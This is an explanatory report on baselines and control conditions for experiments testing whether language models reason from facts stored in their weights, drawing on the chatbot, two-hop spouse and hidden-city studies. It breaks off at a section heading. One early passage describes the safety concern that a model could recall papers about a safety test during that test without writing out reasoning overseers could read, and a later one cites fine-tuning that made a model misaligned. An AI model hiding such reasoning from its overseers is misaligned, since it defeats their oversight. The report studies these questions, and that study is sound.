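# Baselines and control conditions for claims that language models reason from knowledge held in their weights

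## What is being claimed, and why is a good score not enough?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these weights store any knowledge the model has before it receives a prompt. A user can also supply facts in the prompt. In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, although neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. The facts must therefore come from the weights, and the reasoning must happen inside the model, where it can't be read as text.

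Most experiments on this ability follow one pattern. Researchers fine-tune a trained model (train it further) on a smaller set of documents that state some facts, called the premises. They then ask a question whose answer, the conclusion, follows from the premises but appears nowhere in the documents. They also forbid chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model can write before its answer, because a model that writes down the premises puts them back into its context.

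*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) first defined out-of-context reasoning, and its example shows why a correct answer is hard to interpret. Suppose someone asks a model how the chatbot of a made-up company, Latent AI, would reply to a question about the weather, and the model replies in German. The model could have produced the same reply in three ways, and only the third is out-of-context reasoning. First, the prompt may have contained an instruction to use German, which the model only had to read. Second, the training documents may have contained that exact prompt and reply, which the model memorized and repeated. Third, the documents may have said in one place that Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and in another that Pangolin answers in German, and the model combined the two facts.

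Reasoning from recalled facts is also much harder for models than reasoning from facts in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models without chain of thought on questions that chain two real facts. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every question correctly. From memory, they answered 37–64% correctly, although the experimenters had checked that each model knew each fact individually.

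Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model might, during a safety test, recall papers about that test from its training data. If a model could do this only by writing out its reasoning, its overseers could read that reasoning and intervene.

### Two experiments

This report refers repeatedly to two designs. In one, the chatbot experiment, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Narwhal gives the sentiment of a text, and Quokka replies to everything with the sentence "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other two, one answers questions incorrectly and one picks out names. The training documents describe these tasks but never show a tested chatbot performing one. In the main version, each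 description appears in 300 paraphrases, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked by hand for stray examples of the task. Three further, untested chatbots come with 50 worked demonstrations each, to give the model some evidence that a description predicts behaviour.

The test has 100 questions for each of the seven chatbots, and simple automatic checks grade most of the answers. The overall score is the average over the seven tasks. In the easier version, the prompt names the chatbot, so the model needs only one premise. The harder version gives only a description, such as "Latent's AI assistant", so the model has to connect Latent to Pangolin and then Pangolin to German. No document that links Latent to Pangolin mentions German. The models tested were GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are much less capable than current models.

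A question that chains two facts in this way is a two-hop question, and the unnamed item in the middle (here Pangolin) is the bridge entity. Balesni, Korbak and Evans built the second experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025) entirely around such questions. They invented 693 triplets, each consisting of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. The answer is "Showing", and the bridge entity is Hay.

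For 450 of the triplets, the training data contain both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with chain of thought and once without. These demonstrated triplets show the model what a two-hop question looks like and encourage it to learn the general procedure. For the other 243, the training data contain only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers keep the two-hop questions for the test. Each question-and-answer pair appears in 30 wordings, giving 54,000 pairs for the demonstrated triplets and 14,580 for the rest. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and asked the test questions both with chain of thought and with an instruction to answer immediately.

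### What else could produce a good score

A model can often guess correctly when a question has few plausible answers. In Narwhal's task, fragments of poems are either positive or negative, so a model that has learned only the form of the answer will be right about half the time. Guessing also works better when some answers are more common than others. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also a sensible guess from the words "the country of" alone.

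**Prior knowledge.** A model could also answer the same question without retrieving the year 1984, because Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in a great deal of text. Yang and colleagues judged 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset open to some kind of shortcut. Both experiments use invented people and companies mainly because this removes most such shortcuts. It doesn't remove all of them, since the models were already familiar with the tasks in the chatbot experiment (speaking German, giving antonyms) before they encountered Pangolin.

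Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the premise. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names and found that it then behaved in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A similar shift may explain some out-of-context results. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned models through a small set of added weights and examined what those weights did. In some tasks the effect resembled a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal state whatever the prompt. On a task about learned functions, they extracted such a vector and applied it to every prompt. It matched the fine-tuned model when applied in early layers, though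 with more variance and worse generalization.

The chatbot experiment shows how high a score a shift alone could produce. A model that gave Quokka's sentence in reply to every prompt would get full marks on one of the seven tasks and close to nothing on the others, averaging about 14% without connecting any name with any task. GPT-3 averaged 17% in one version of the experiment, so that average alone is weak evidence that it made such connections. In another version, though, it also did well on calling codes and antonyms, where no stock phrase could produce the right answers.

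A model may link two things because they appeared together in training, whether or not one follows from the other. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on invented people. The training data gave one fact about every person, such as their city of residence, and a second attribute paired with that fact for a fifth of them. The models then had to predict the second attribute for everyone else. When the pairing was real (people who live in Paris speak French), the models ranked the right answer first almost every time. They also learned arbitrary pairings, such as between a person's country and the programming language they use, or, in one dataset, between cities and deliberately wrong languages.

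The score was the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. A model that ranked the five candidates of the right type above the rest, but in random order, would average 2. Half of the twenty averages for arbitrary pairings were below 1, but two of Qwen-2-7B's were above 3.5.

If a model will learn that Parisians speak Japanese from a few examples, then its answer that a new Parisian speaks French is weak evidence that it used what it knows about Paris. This is true even if the models' conclusion about programming languages was reasonable. One could argue that it was, since everyone from a given country in their training data used the same one, and a careful reader would have concluded the same. Terminology adds to the confusion. Huang and colleagues count any such association as out-of-context reasoning, with or without a causal link, while Berglund and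 colleagues mean a connection that takes some understanding to see, though they admit that they do not define that understanding rigorously.

**The conclusion was in the training data.** With invented facts, this would happen through a leak, such as a paraphrase of Pangolin's description that includes a German sentence. It is much harder to rule out for real facts, because most developers do not release their training data. Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents as a stand-in for that data and dropped every question whose subject and answer occurred in the same document. Documents that don't state the conclusion can still help a model if they mention its subject and answer together. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a triplet in one document, models began to answer some two-hop questions without chain of thought. No document stated where Russ's spouse was born, but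 Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to predict "Showing" from "Russ" because the two names appeared together.

More than one explanation for a model's answer can be true at once. Balesni and colleagues mention that Lindsey and colleagues found circuits for real two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside circuits that take a shortcut to the same answer.

### The comparison that every control approximates

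Berglund and colleagues put the central condition in a footnote. A document counts as the source of an answer only if the model would not have given the same answer without training on it, or on another document with the same information. Write *D* for the full training data, *d* for all the documents that carry the premise, *q* for the test question and *c* for the conclusion. The quantity of interest is then

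effect of the premise = P(*c* | *q*, model trained on *D*) − P(*c* | *q*, model trained on *D* without *d*)

where P is the probability that the model gives the answer *c*.

The second term is a counterfactual, which researchers can only approximate. They have to remove all 300 paraphrases of a description, because even one left in carries the same information. Removing them also shortens the training and removes most mentions of German, and either change could affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the premise. Replacing them with other documents solves that problem but introduces new content. Two training runs on identical data also differ somewhat by chance, so the comparison needs several runs of each model. If the premise was in the original training data of a large commercial model, outside researchers cannot run the comparison.

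A large effect shows that the premise mattered, but not that the model reasoned. The models that had learned to pair countries with programming languages would pass this test easily, because without the sentence about where a person lives they would have no basis for choosing a language. An experiment may therefore need a control that keeps all the names and wordings and breaks only the links between them.

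Removing the premise also makes the model fail whether it would have drawn the conclusion during training or when asked the question. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans, an author of both experiments, describes the two possibilities. The model might retrieve the premises in sequence at test time and combine them within its forward passes, the runs through the network that each produce one piece of text. Or training may already have combined them, leaving the model a single fact to look up. Evans thinks it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a hundred premises in sequence without writing anything down, so success on a very long chain would suggest that the premises were combined during training. For two hops, both routes are plausible and yield the same score.

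### What else could produce a poor score

A failure can also have several explanations. The model may not have learned the facts. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, it failed the chatbot test, but it had some success when they replaced the copies with paraphrases. The model may also not have understood what the test wanted. The GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models in that experiment had not been trained to follow instructions, and their results on the harder version depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The task may also be too hard even when the facts are available to the model. A model that knows what Aardvark does will still fail on Zimbabwe if it does not know Zimbabwe's calling code.

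Showing that a model can recall each fact separately is not enough to blame its failure to combine them on reasoning. In the spouse experiment, the models recalled the single facts but answered the two-hop questions at chance level without chain of thought. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers another explanation for this kind of pattern. Shi fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to replace a known fact, such as a person's citizenship, and then asked for something that depends on it, such as that country's head of state. The models recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time and could recall most of the second facts, but got only about 30% of the two-hop questions right. Shi then replaced the internal state at the words for the bridge entity with the state that the original model has when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy rose substantially, roughly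 doubling on one of the models. On this account, the reasoning was intact, and fine-tuning had stored the fact in a form that the model could output but not use to answer the two-hop questions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and replacing an old fact is not quite the same as adding a new one.

The table pairs each explanation with the control that most directly addresses it.

| Explanation | Control |
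|---|---|
| *Of a good score* | |
| Guessing | Shuffled-prompt baseline: ask the fine-tuned model about a different item and see how probable the original answer remains. Permuted-answer baseline: exchange the correct answers among the questions at random and measure how badly the model predicts them |
| Prior knowledge | Untrained baseline: test the same model before fine-tuning |
| General shift | Missing-premise control: fine-tune on the same data with the needed fact removed or replaced |
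| Association without inference | Scrambled-facts control: fine-tune on the same items and wordings with the links randomized |
| Conclusion seen in training | Search of the training data, with a conclusion-trained model (one fine-tuned on the conclusion itself) for comparison |
| *Of a poor score* | |
| Facts not learned | Direct questions about each premise |
| Test format not understood | Positive control: a condition in the same format where the model should succeed |
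| Task too hard even with the facts in view | In-context reference: put the premises in the prompt |

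## How well could a model do by guessing?

To interpret a score, researchers need to know what the model would have scored without using the premises. The simplest estimate is uniform chance, which is one divided by the number of possible answers, or 20% on a question with five options. This estimate is accurate only if the model always picks one of the options and is equally likely to pick each. Real models sometimes refuse to answer or answer in the wrong form, which can put their scores below uniform chance. They also favour famous cities, small numbers and answers that were common in training, and can score above uniform chance when those answers happen to be right.

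Researchers usually measure how well a model could do by guessing. They can test the model before fine-tuning, ask the fine-tuned model about the wrong item, or mark its answers against a shuffled answer key, but each method can mislead.

### Testing the model before fine-tuning

The untrained baseline is the model's score on the same questions, with the same prompt, before it has been trained on any premise. Any points it scores then come from prior knowledge, guessing or grading errors.

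In the chatbot experiment, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned it on identical copies of each description, for up to five passes through the data, and it scored at most 6%. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one of the seven tasks. With paraphrases, the score rose to 17%. Worked demonstrations without paraphrases did not raise the score above the untrained baseline.

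The grading explanation is plausible, but it would require a lot of noise in the grading. The overall score is an average over seven tasks, so if one task accounts for a rise of four points, its own score must have risen by about 28. The most likely candidate is Albatross, the chatbot that answers questions incorrectly. Berglund and colleagues found this task harder to grade than the others and had ChatGPT decide whether each reply was factually wrong. A model that has learned nothing about Albatross will still get credit whenever it happens to be wrong. Noise in one task can't explain the 15-point gap for paraphrased descriptions, because even a rise from zero to full marks on that task would add only 14 points to the average. A mixture of grading noise and a habit of repeating Quokka's sentence could still produce the gap, and the untrained baseline can't rule that out, because the model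 had no such habit before fine-tuning.

An untrained baseline also applies to only one model and one prompt. With both paraphrases and demonstrations in the training data, GPT-3 scored between 5% and 42% across seven prompts, some of which invited it to think aloud. On the harder version of the test, which requires two premises, the best score was 9%. LLaMA-13B achieved that score, so subtracting GPT-3's 2% floor from it would be a mistake. Berglund and colleagues instead base their claim about the harder version on the finding that, with one particular prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of Pangolin's test questions, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

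The 2% also looks too low to be the score from guessing. Guessing would get half of Narwhal's questions right, which alone would add seven points to the average. The untrained model evidently wasn't choosing between "positive" and "negative". Even after training with paraphrases and demonstrations, GPT-3 got only about 10% on Narwhal's questions. The grader accepted a reply only if it contained the right word and not the other one. A model that doesn't answer in the expected form can therefore score far below chance on a two-way choice, and if its form later improves, the higher score will look like a gain in knowledge.

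### When the untrained model refuses

Models trained for conversation can also score too low because they decline to answer. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *Connecting the Dots*, where they fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337", then asked which city it was. A model without this fine-tuning has never encountered the name, so it usually, and sensibly, refuses to answer.

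Fine-tuning changes this, because every training document shows the model giving a definite answer. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time before fine-tuning and never afterwards, and that when it does answer, it says "Paris" a fifth of the time because Paris is famous. If City 50337 is Paris, the model's score rises from 1% to 20%, although it has learned nothing from the distances. A researcher who compared this score with the untrained baseline would credit all 19 points to reasoning.

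Excluding refusals helps only partly, because the few remaining answers give a noisy estimate and the cases where a model does guess may not be typical.

### Five tasks with something to infer

In the chatbot experiment, a document states outright that Pangolin answers in German. Treutlein and colleagues needed a better guessing baseline because they were testing whether a model could infer a fact from many documents when no single one states it. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, and they built five tasks to test it.

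The five hidden places in the city task are Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each is named only by a random five-digit number. Each training document gives the distance or compass direction between one of these places and another city, almost always a known one at least 2,000 km away, so that the model can't work out the location from a close neighbour. Treutlein and colleagues added up to 200 km of random error to each distance and rounded the result, so that it wouldn't exactly match a distance the model might have memorized. After training on about 5,000 documents for each place, the model has to say which city or country a number refers to, or which food is common there.

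The function task uses 19 simple functions on numbers, such as adding 14, dividing by 3 and rounding down, or testing whether a number is even. Each function has a random six-letter name. A typical training document is a short Python program that applies one function to one number, followed by the output. After training, the model has to write out the function's definition or find an input that produces a given output.

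The other tasks use the same idea. In one, the model sees single flips of four named coins and has to infer which are biased and in which direction. In another, it sees whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even, and has to infer each variable's value. The last task mixes two functions and gives the model no name for either.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on every task except the functions, which would have cost too much. Both models have long been superseded. On the city and function tasks, they fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, drawing new names for each, so a lucky match between a name and its answer is unlikely to explain the average score. The score is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. For longer answers, they estimated this probability by sampling several replies.

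### Asking about the wrong item

For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues used what this report calls a shuffled-prompt baseline. On the function task it works as follows.

1. Take one function, say the one that adds 14, and call its random name f1.
2. Ask the fine-tuned model what f1 computes, and record how often it gives a correct definition. This is its score on f1. The researchers ran the code that the model wrote, so any definition that computes the same thing counts.
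3. Keep "x + 14" as the answer to look for, but ask about f2, f3 and so on. Record how often the model still answers "x + 14".
4. Do the same for all 19 functions, and average the scores and the baselines separately.

If the model answers "x + 14" as often for f2 as for f1, it tends to give that answer whichever function it is asked about. Both rates come from the same fine-tuned model, so any effect of fine-tuning that applies to all prompts, such as making the model more willing to answer, affects both. Comparing the two rates therefore removes the problem with refusals.

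Treutlein and colleagues put this baseline at 1/19, or about 5%, for a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions. Whether that is right depends on a detail: can the random draw in step 3 include f1 itself? Write *N* for the number of items, *a* for the model's average score and *v* for the average probability that its reply is one of the *N* valid answers at all. If the draw covers all the names equally,

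baseline with the right name included = *v* / *N*

This follows from adding up the probabilities for every pairing of a name with a definition. Each name contributes *v* on average, so the total is *Nv*, and dividing by the *N*² pairings gives an average of *v*/*N*. With 19 functions and no invalid replies, that average is 1/19 for every model, however accurate it is. Even a perfect model answers "x + 14" only when the draw lands on f1, which happens one time in 19.

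If the draw leaves out the right name, the *N* correct pairings drop out of the sum, and

baseline with the right name excluded = (*v* − *a*) / (*N* − 1)

Now a perfect model scores 0, because it never gives f1's definition for any other function. A model that guesses evenly still scores 1/19. The paper's wording is inconsistent. Its main text and appendix both describe the draw as taking "other" names, which suggests that a perfect model should score 0, but the main text gives 1/19 without an exception for models that have learned the functions.

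The inconsistency matters little with 19 functions. The score minus the baseline is (*Na* − *v*) / *N* if the baseline includes the right name and (*Na* − *v*) / (*N* − 1) if it doesn't. This difference has the same sign either way, but excluding the right name makes it *N* / (*N* − 1) times as large, an increase of less than 6% here. With only two items, excluding the right name would double the apparent effect. Researchers who test only a few items should therefore state which rule they used.

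Invalid replies also complicate the comparison. For some random names beginning with "py", the model printed a technical label for a Python object instead of a definition. Treutlein and colleagues point out that irrelevant replies push the baseline below 1/19, which makes it easier to beat. But they also lower the score of a model that is only guessing, and by the same proportion if they are equally common for every name. The measured baseline is therefore still fair, while a fixed figure such as 1/19 can be too high.

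A model can beat this baseline without having identified any of the functions. Of the 19 functions, 15 return whole numbers, two return true or false, and two return decimals. A model that has learned only which kind of output each name produces, and guesses evenly among the functions of that kind, would be right 1/15 of the time on the 15 functions and half the time on the other four. Its average would be 3/19, or 16%, which is three times the baseline. Such a model has inferred something from its training data, but much less than a definition. A test for the definition itself should take its wrong prompts only from functions with the same kind of output.

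The baseline also doesn't account for what the model knew before fine-tuning. If the items were real people instead of random strings, a model might already know every conclusion. It would then answer correctly about the right person and rarely give the same answer about anyone else, so the gap would be large even though fine-tuning had contributed nothing. The untrained baseline would reveal this, so experiments on real facts need both baselines.

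### Why some tasks need a different floor

The appendices of *Connecting the Dots* describe several departures from the shuffled-prompt baseline. The table lists the main ones, along with the score a model would get if it always gave a valid answer but knew nothing about the item it was asked about.

| Task and question | Baseline | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, free answer | Probability of the answer across prompts about all five places | At most 20% |
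| Cities, multiple choice | Untrained model | 20% if it has no favourites |
| Functions, definition | Shuffled prompts | 1/19, about 5% |
| Functions, combining two | Outputs marked against answers for other inputs | Depends on the range of outputs |
| Coins, two options | Fixed at 50% | 50% |
| Coins, biased or fair | How often the model calls fair coins biased | Equal to the model's own score |
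| Unnamed mixture, which two functions | How often models choose any given pair | 10%, with ten possible pairs |
| Unnamed mixture, how many functions | Untrained model | About 20% for GPT-3.5, less for GPT-4 |
| Hidden variables | Probability of the answer across all prompts | 50% |

Refusals are not a problem on the multiple-choice questions about cities, because the model only has to name a letter. However, an untrained model may pick the right answer just because it is the largest city on the list, and testing that model shows directly whether it does.

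The researchers found one such preference while writing the questions. They first used the countries nearest the correct one as the wrong options, and even an untrained model did too well because it tended to pick the country in the middle of the group. They then built the list around a different country so that the correct one was no longer in the middle. For Paris, the options are Belgium's neighbours: the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

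Shuffling the answers can't provide a baseline when the correct answer never changes. In the mixture task, every model trained on exactly two functions, so the answer to "how many functions?" is always two. For this question, Treutlein and colleagues instead tested the models before that training, forcing them to choose one of five letters. GPT-3.5 chose the correct letter about 20% of the time, as expected from uniform guessing, but GPT-4 did so substantially less often.

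The coin task shows how a fixed 50% baseline can work if the design is balanced. The researchers trained half of the models on coins with a bias of 0.8 and half on coins with a bias of 0.7, then asked which of the two biases a coin had. Every model preferred 0.8, which is right for half of the models and so scores no better than guessing overall. However, models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models from the strength of the preference alone.

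To test whether a model could tell biased coins from fair ones, they compared how often it called biased coins biased with a baseline of how often it called fair coins biased. A model that calls every coin biased has the same rate for both, so it scores no better than the baseline. By this measure, GPT-3.5 failed to tell biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did well.

Invalid answers were also a problem for questions about the hidden variables. Fine-tuning had taught the models to reply with 0 or 1, and they sometimes did this even when the question called for "True" or a piece of text. A model could therefore score below 50% and still be above its measured baseline. For the summary charts, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1, so that guessing would again score 50%. When asked directly for a variable's value, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 80% of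 the time on average.

### What the models scored on cities and functions

When asked to name the hidden city, the GPT-3.5 models were right 56% of the time on average. The baseline for this question can't average more than 20%, because it follows the *v* / *N* formula with five places. On the food questions, the models gave 57% probability to the correct dish out of five, where the four wrong dishes came from nearby countries. Uniform chance is 20%, and the fine-tuned models also outperformed the untrained one. The food result is more interesting because the model has to infer the country from distances and then the dish from the country. The researchers had kept only dishes that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country, so unfamiliarity with the dishes shouldn't have held it back.

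These scores apply to places that the model was already inclined to name. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for this reason. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The baseline shows that a tendency to answer Paris does not explain the 56%, but it doesn't test whether the method would work for a less famous city.

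Results varied by function. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. A single function needs its own baseline, because the limit of 1/19 applies only to the average over all functions. A model that answered "x + 2" for every kind of addition would have a baseline far above 5% on x + 2.

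Researchers can also lower the guessing baseline by making answers less predictable. Treutlein and colleagues tested functions that only add or subtract a constant, drawn at random from roughly −1,000 to 1,000. The models could define and invert even x + 883. A model is unlikely to favour 883 before training, but it could still confuse one trained function with another, so shuffled prompts remain useful.

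Treutlein and colleagues also asked the models to apply one function to the output of another, or to add or subtract the outputs of two functions. This was the only test for which they provided training examples of the same kind of question, using eight other functions. To estimate what guessing would score, they marked each model's outputs against the correct answers for different inputs. If a function returns only 0 or 1, a mismatched answer is right about half the time, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing. The models beat this baseline by 6 points when they applied one function after another and by 20 points when they added or subtracted outputs. The researchers describe this as a weak but statistically significant ability to combine what the models had learned.

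### Marking against the wrong answer key

Accuracy can miss partial knowledge. If a model gives the right city a probability of 2%, but would give that city only 0.5% for any other question, it has learned something even though its top answer is wrong. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities therefore often use its loss, the average of −log P over the test questions, where P is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A lower loss is better, and a model that was certain of every correct answer would have a loss of zero.

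For a permuted-answer baseline, they exchange the correct answers among the questions at random and compute the loss again. With *n* questions *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, answers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and a random reordering π of the numbers 1 to *n*, the two quantities are

true loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*c*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ)

permuted loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*c*_π(i) | *q*ᵢ)

Suppose the model gives each answer the same probability whatever the question. Then the two sums contain the same terms in a different order, so the losses are equal. This holds however well the model has learned which answers are common. If the model has learned something about individual questions, the true loss will normally be lower.

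Balesni and colleagues used this baseline in the spouse experiment. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the loss on the true two-hop answers was nearly identical to the loss on the permuted ones throughout training, and it stopped falling well above zero. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers reported only accuracy.

This is stronger evidence of failure than accuracy alone. If the models had given the correct city even slightly more probability across many questions, the two losses should have differed. In a follow-up, the researchers trained one set of facts into Llama 3's early layers and the other into later layers, so that the model could look them up in the order the question requires. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

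Permuting answers and shuffling prompts both break the match between question and answer, the first by changing the answer and the second by changing the question. If researchers average the plain probabilities over every possible pairing, the two methods give the same number. They differ in practice mainly because permuted baselines are usually reported as a loss rather than a probability. Neither method changes the training data. Randomizing the facts that the model learns from is a separate control, covered in its own section.

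The permuted-answer baseline can also mislead when a test mixes types of question. If some questions ask about birthplaces and others about professions, permuting all the answers together will often pair a birthplace question with "dentist". A model that knows only that a birthplace is a city will then appear to know facts about individuals. Answers should therefore be permuted only among questions of the same type. The spouse experiment avoided this problem because every test question asked for a city of birth.

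The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because loss has no upper limit. A model that is confident and correct will give almost no probability to the permuted answers, so its loss on them will be very large, and a few such questions can dominate the average. Equal losses are ambiguous too, since a model could do better than chance on some questions and be confidently wrong on others, with the two effects canceling out. It helps to look at the distribution of losses across questions as well as the mean.

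### An example with uneven answers

Suppose 100 test questions ask where different people's spouses were born. The answer is Paris for 70 of them, and Lyon, Nice and Lille for 10 each. The training data have the same proportions, which a model can learn without connecting any person to any city.

A model that picks among the four cities evenly will get 25% right. One that names each city as often as it occurs gets

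0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

or 52%, and one that always says "Paris" gets 70%. None of these models has used a fact about a spouse, yet two of them score at least twice uniform chance. Loss has the same problem. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 for even guessing and 0.94 for a model that matches the frequencies.

The untrained baseline would probably not reveal the problem. Before fine-tuning, the model has not been trained on this dataset, where Paris accounts for 70% of the answers. It might refuse to answer, or guess cities that are not on the list, and score close to zero, which would make the jump to 70% after fine-tuning look like a great success.

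Shuffled prompts and permuted answers both reveal this kind of guessing. A model that always answers "Paris" does so whoever the question is about, so its score stays at 70% when the questions and answers no longer match. The table also includes two models that have some of the facts in their weights. One has the answers to 40% of the questions, spread evenly over the cities, and answers "Paris" to the rest.

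| What the model does | Score | Uniform chance | Shuffled or permuted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks evenly among the four cities | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Matches the frequencies | 52% | 25% | 52% |
| Always says "Paris" | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| Knows 40% of the answers, otherwise says "Paris" | 82% | 25% | 63% |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 52% |

For the three models that only guess, the baseline equals the score whatever their strategy, provided both are averaged in the same way. If the researchers average the score over the 100 questions but the baseline over the four cities, the model that always says "Paris" gets a score of 70% and a baseline of 25%, so it again appears to do better than guessing. Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem on the function task, because each function counts once in both averages.

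For the last two models, the baseline is harder to interpret. A model that answers every question correctly still matches 52% of the shuffled answers because many of them are "Paris", so its gap of 48 points doesn't mean that its weights hold only half of the facts.

The model that knows 40% of the answers scores 82%, which is 19 points above its shuffled baseline. If it had never seen the facts, it would have answered "Paris" to every question and scored 70%, so knowing the facts added 12 points. Comparing the model with the shuffled baseline overstates this gain because the baseline estimates how the model would guess without the facts from its current answers, including the ones it knows. A simple precaution is to report the score for always giving the most common answer, which here is 70%. That is also what this model would score without the facts, but researchers don't usually know how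 a model would guess. To measure what the facts contributed, they would have to train a second model without them.

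## Does the gain come from the needed fact or from fine-tuning as such?

Fine-tuning on definite answers can make a model refuse less and guess more, as with the hidden cities, and can also change the length, style and format of its replies. Any of these changes can raise a test score, and a researcher who relies on a comparison with the untrained model will attribute all of their effects to the premise.

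Fine-tuning can change a model within a few training steps, and the changes also affect text unrelated to the training topic. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned (it gave answers its developers would not want) after 5–10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless human data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. The activations differed even on the first few words of random text, and adding that difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

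### Building a model that lacks one fact

To train a missing-premise control, researchers start from the same original model and use the same documents, format and number of steps, but remove or replace every document that contains the premise.

When researchers delete the descriptions of the needed fact, they can keep the training equally long by adding the same number of descriptions of a chatbot that the test never mentions. They can also replace the fact, "Pangolin answers in German", with a contrary one, such as "Pangolin answers in Finnish". This is a stricter test because the model trained on the contrary fact should reply in Finnish, whereas after a deletion it only has to fail to reply in German. However, training on the Finnish descriptions may make a model less likely to use German than a model trained on nothing about Pangolin. The difference in scores would then overstate what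 the German descriptions added.

Replacement also works for other kinds of training data. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tests whether training on reasoning makes models misaligned, or whether any fine-tuning would do the same. In one of the original school mathematics problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The control data keep the story but change the question to what Natalia sold, so the model can copy the answer from the text. The control is imperfect because the copied answers are also much shorter than the worked calculations.

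### Four models for a two-hop question

A two-hop claim needs more than one control, because either premise might raise the score without the other. In the harder version of the chatbot experiment, the test question is how Latent's assistant would reply. Researchers could train four models, one on both premises, one on each premise alone, and one on neither, and count the replies in German. Facts about unrelated companies and chatbots would replace any missing premise. The percentages below are invented.

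| Facts in the training documents | Replies in German (invented) |
|---|---|
| Latent makes Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German | 45% |
| Only that Latent makes Pangolin | 5% |
| Only that Pangolin answers in German | 16% |
| Neither | 4% |

Adding the German descriptions raises the score by 12 points even when the model can't know that Latent makes Pangolin. Hundreds of documents about German may simply have made it more likely to use the language. When the model also knows who makes Pangolin, the same descriptions raise the score by 40 points. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

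interaction = (both − maker only) − (language only − neither) = (45 − 5) − (16 − 4) = 28 points

A researcher who compared only the first and last models would credit 41 points to combining the facts. If only one control can be run, it should be the model trained on Pangolin's language but not its maker, since it was trained on just as much text about German as the last model. The last model beats this control by 29 points, which is close to the interaction.

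Berglund and colleagues could easily have checked the German replies about Latent's assistant in much this way. Their models from the easier version were trained on the same descriptions of Pangolin but on nothing about Latent. If those models rarely replied in German to the same prompt, the case for two-hop reasoning would be much stronger.

Interactions are harder to measure precisely than simple differences. If chance variation between training runs gives each model's average score a standard error of *s*, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4*s*. The interaction, which is the difference between two such differences, has a standard error of 2*s*. To measure it as precisely as a simple difference, researchers need twice as many runs of each model. They also need four kinds of model instead of two, so the total number of runs is four times as large.

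The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose a model replies in German 10% of the time with neither premise, 30% with either one alone and 62% with both. Adding the two 20-point gains would give only 50%, so the interaction is 12 points. But each premise alone multiplies the odds of a German reply by about 3.9, and multiplying the original odds by 3.9 twice also gives about 62%, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. This problem doesn't arise if neither premise has any effect alone, because an increase with both is then an interaction on any scale.

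### A reward for speaking German

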